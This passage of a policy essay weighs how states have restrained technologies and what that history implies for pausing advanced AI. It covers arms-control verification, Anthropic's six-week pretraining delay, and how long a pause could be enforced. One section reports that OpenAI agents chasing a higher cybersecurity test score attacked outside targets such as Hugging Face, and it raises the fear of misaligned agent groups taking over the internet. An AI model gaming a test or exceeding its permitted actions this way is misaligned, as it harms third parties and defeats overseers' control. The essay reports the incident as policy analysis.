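None of the six drivers corresponds to feasibility. Most are reasons to stop, and two governments can both have good reasons to stop and still fail to agree.

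### Which weapons states can check

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), studies one obstacle to agreement, the difficulty of checking that the other side is complying. They started from a list of technologies, so their comparison includes weapons that no treaty has limited. It covers 24 kinds of weapon or weapon platform, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time.

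Vaynman and Volpe scored each episode on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need more intrusive inspections. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail.

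Five episodes belong there: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Only the biological weapons episode produced an agreement, and it has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judge that, of all 29 episodes, 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Because they made these judgements themselves, the tally is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

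Cases in which the technology changed are more convincing. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspections. Civilian and military spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Both governments saw dangers in both arms races, so security fears alone can't explain why they limited missiles and not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics mattered too, and claim only that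 technology had a separate effect.

Scharre and Lamberth count the history of anti-satellite weapons as a success because the two superpowers tacitly held back from deploying them. Vaynman and Volpe looked for agreements in the same history and found none. By Maas's definition, the case could qualify as restraint without a treaty.

In the appendix to their paper, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they excluded components such as semiconductors because states had little reason to limit them and including them would have made their theory look stronger than it is. Maas sets no comparable rules for what belongs in his collection. But Vaynman and Volpe include only weapons that states have deployed, which leaves out radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and every other weapon in Maas's collection that never entered service.

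## What the drivers imply for restraining advanced AI

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says the historical cases should make people less pessimistic about restraining AI, but he finds no "blueprint for a reliable policy path" in them. He recommends restraint as a backup strategy. He notes that most longtermists want to see advanced AI built eventually because it could bring great scientific and economic gains. They might favour giving it up permanently if getting it to act on human values looked nearly impossible.

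### Three conditions, four years later

Maas names three features that helped states unilaterally hold back technologies: a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged all three absent or weaker for AI.

AI clearly has profitable uses now. The nuclear-powered bomber never earned anything, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, has made a profit for two consecutive quarters, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Two quarters isn't long, but a company with paying customers doesn't need the government to renew its budget, as Sweden's bomb programme did.

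Nobody is in sole charge of AI either. Maas's list does include one AI project with a single owner, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the early 1990s it ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. No single agency could stop AI development that way today. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

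Maas's judgement about public aversion is out of date. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share of Swedes to the 64% opposed the bomb by 1965, but they were rejecting a weapon outright. Americans who want AI to develop more slowly may still want to use it, and most of those polled also thought economic growth was highly important.

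### What now pushes each way

Economics contributed to restraint in all six historical cases, but it mostly pushes AI forward. Amodei describes one commercial pressure towards caution. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become interested in the practice. This may well raise standards, but it gives no company a reason to stop building AI. He also concedes that a company has more of this influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

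Security is a strong reason both for and against restraint. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused its model training after the breach.

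Fear of China works against restraint. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The American radiological weapons programme lost momentum partly because officials knew of no rival, a condition that does not hold for AI.

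Winning also has dangers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they thought American AI threatened their survival. It suggests that the United States show it would not use AI to threaten them in this way. That would limit how the country uses AI, but not whether it builds it.

The ethical arguments are divided too, because a delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, tries to weigh the two sides. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far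 more capable than people) would end both dangers completely, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily do that, but he is less sure about decades. His estimate depends on researchers using the time well.

Law has done little to restrain AI in the United States so far. In September, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews, which Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as a form of self-policing. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block dangerous models. He also says, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law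 and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits.

The law can also obstruct restraint. Amodei says that some ways for companies to slow down together are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals. Legal doubts held back England's sawmills, but with AI they discourage companies from agreeing to slow down, so development continues.

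Public pressure has grown but has no obvious political outlet. Data centres have become an issue in major political races, and 67% of those polled disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. By contrast, Swedish opponents of nuclear weapons could work through a governing party that was already split. Pressure also comes from inside the industry. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to pace development. Critics replied that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

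Of the drivers, bureaucratic politics has done the least to restrain advanced AI. A finance minister was able to block the Soviet computer network because it needed state money and ministries' cooperation, but American AI companies need much less of either. The nearest equivalent is the dispute over whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws. Differing state rules might slow the companies down, but a federal ban on such rules, with nothing in their place, would speed them up.

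### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. In it, Amodei says the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He also says that no incident prompted the decision.

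This is a delay, not restraint, because Anthropic intends to start in January. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Acting on that promise would be restraint in Maas's sense, and unilateral restraint if no other company joined.

The stated reasons fit the security driver, and neither cost nor public opinion appears in the passage. One forum commenter wondered whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to steps in the same essay that involve a bigger sacrifice, such as moving researchers from improving models to making them safe. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's records, and Maas describes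 the same difficulty with older cases.

The six-week delay probably achieves little by itself. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

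Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The group's estimates for these rules assume that companies apply them again and again as AI improves:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
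|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty and come from a single model. If they are roughly right, a short wait before using each new model for research achieves more than a long wait before a single training run.

Other companies are free to ignore Anthropic's example, and the American government has shown little interest in making them follow it. On 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, Trump spoke to leaders of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust regulations". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him opposing "globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI",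 SI being his term for AI. The words "anything to control and stifle SI" leave much less room for domestic law than opposition to "globalist" rules alone would. Trump also said in the speech that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

A voluntary six-week delay doesn't meet the standard that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already proposed after earlier slowdowns at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed pacing that others could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

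### Maas's levers

Maas suggests that lawyers could influence how policymakers see AI, change the interests of rival institutions, or redirect investment in hardware.

Views of AI can change quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to slow down. Trump, by contrast, said in September that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Rules that oblige companies to report incidents would at least give officials the evidence. But it took an actual breach to shake Altman, and no rule can ensure that such a breach will be harmless.

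The institutional lever would mean giving an organisation both a reason and the power to say no. The opponents of the Soviet network had that power in practice. Carlsmith compares AI regulators with the American aviation authority, which certifies aircraft without building any. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. Amodei says they check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents, but have no veto.

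Maas's point about hardware concerns cases like the neglect of neural networks. Deliberately holding back today's AI in the same way would be difficult because its developers already have the chips they need and the income to buy more. Governments also use hardware to decide who can build AI at all. Business Standard notes that days before Trump's speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. This is closer to restraint imposed by outsiders, and it does nothing to slow American companies.

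### Could a longer pause work?

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few prizes would justify that.

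The argument works only if both governments believe something like those numbers. Carlsmith accepts that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may rush anyway, and Trump's remarks suggest that this is a real obstacle. Even if both governments were worried, they would need some way to check on each other.

A company acting alone can use its lead, which in this race is a few months, to work on safety, or it can drop out and leave the race to others. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the report proposed a joint pause with verification. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start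 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call for a pause is genuine.

Even if states kept to an agreement, it would become harder to enforce, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the amount needed halves every eight months. If the leaders stop and a rogue project carries on with a small share of their computing power, it catches up after:

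months to catch up = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ share)

That takes about 27 months with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and about 53 months with a hundredth. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of a few years might be enforceable, but has serious doubts about one lasting decades.

The argument depends on Carlsmith's eight-month figure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and Carlsmith's figure is close to the slow end of that range. At the fast end, the project with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in under seven months. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people and chips would be devoted to it, which is plausible as long as AI systems can't do the research themselves.

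Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical, such as the release of a dangerous model. The reversible ones include companies' political influence and states' refusal to allow inspections. If he is right, waiting for politics to improve is risky, because the technical options may be gone by then.

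Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so his argument would support acting early at almost any date. But the steps he asks for now are fairly modest. Governments would track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places.

Others fear the opposite problem, that enforcing a long pause would require tyranny. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has argued that a ban would need a global government and so raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Heninger replies in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that ordinary regulation has stopped progress in particular industries before. No nuclear power plant started in the United States after 1978 was finished until 2023, because regulators made the plants uneconomic. Someone in 1978 who learned this would happen might have expected war or a police state,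 but the rest of the economy kept growing.

Heninger also argues that innovation clusters in a few places and does not simply move abroad when regulators crush it, so preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread. He acknowledges that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies, and that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. His evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, and he claims little about pauses of 1,000 years.

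Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than he suggests, because electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, while AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell. But his view and Barnett's are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Before anyone builds a dangerous model, a government only has to monitor a limited number of large data centres, which is ordinary regulation. Once such a model exists, the government would have to monitor every small cluster that could run a copy, which makes Belrose's fear much more reasonable.

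Nuclear history is also the most common source of models for an international agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it, including Maas's 2019 article. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because failed policies also offer lessons. Some of the works propose controlling chips much as states control uranium. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nothing in the nuclear case resembles a trained model that anyone can copy.

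Hatz discusses the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety and also keep its export controls on chips, which gives China a similar reason to refuse.
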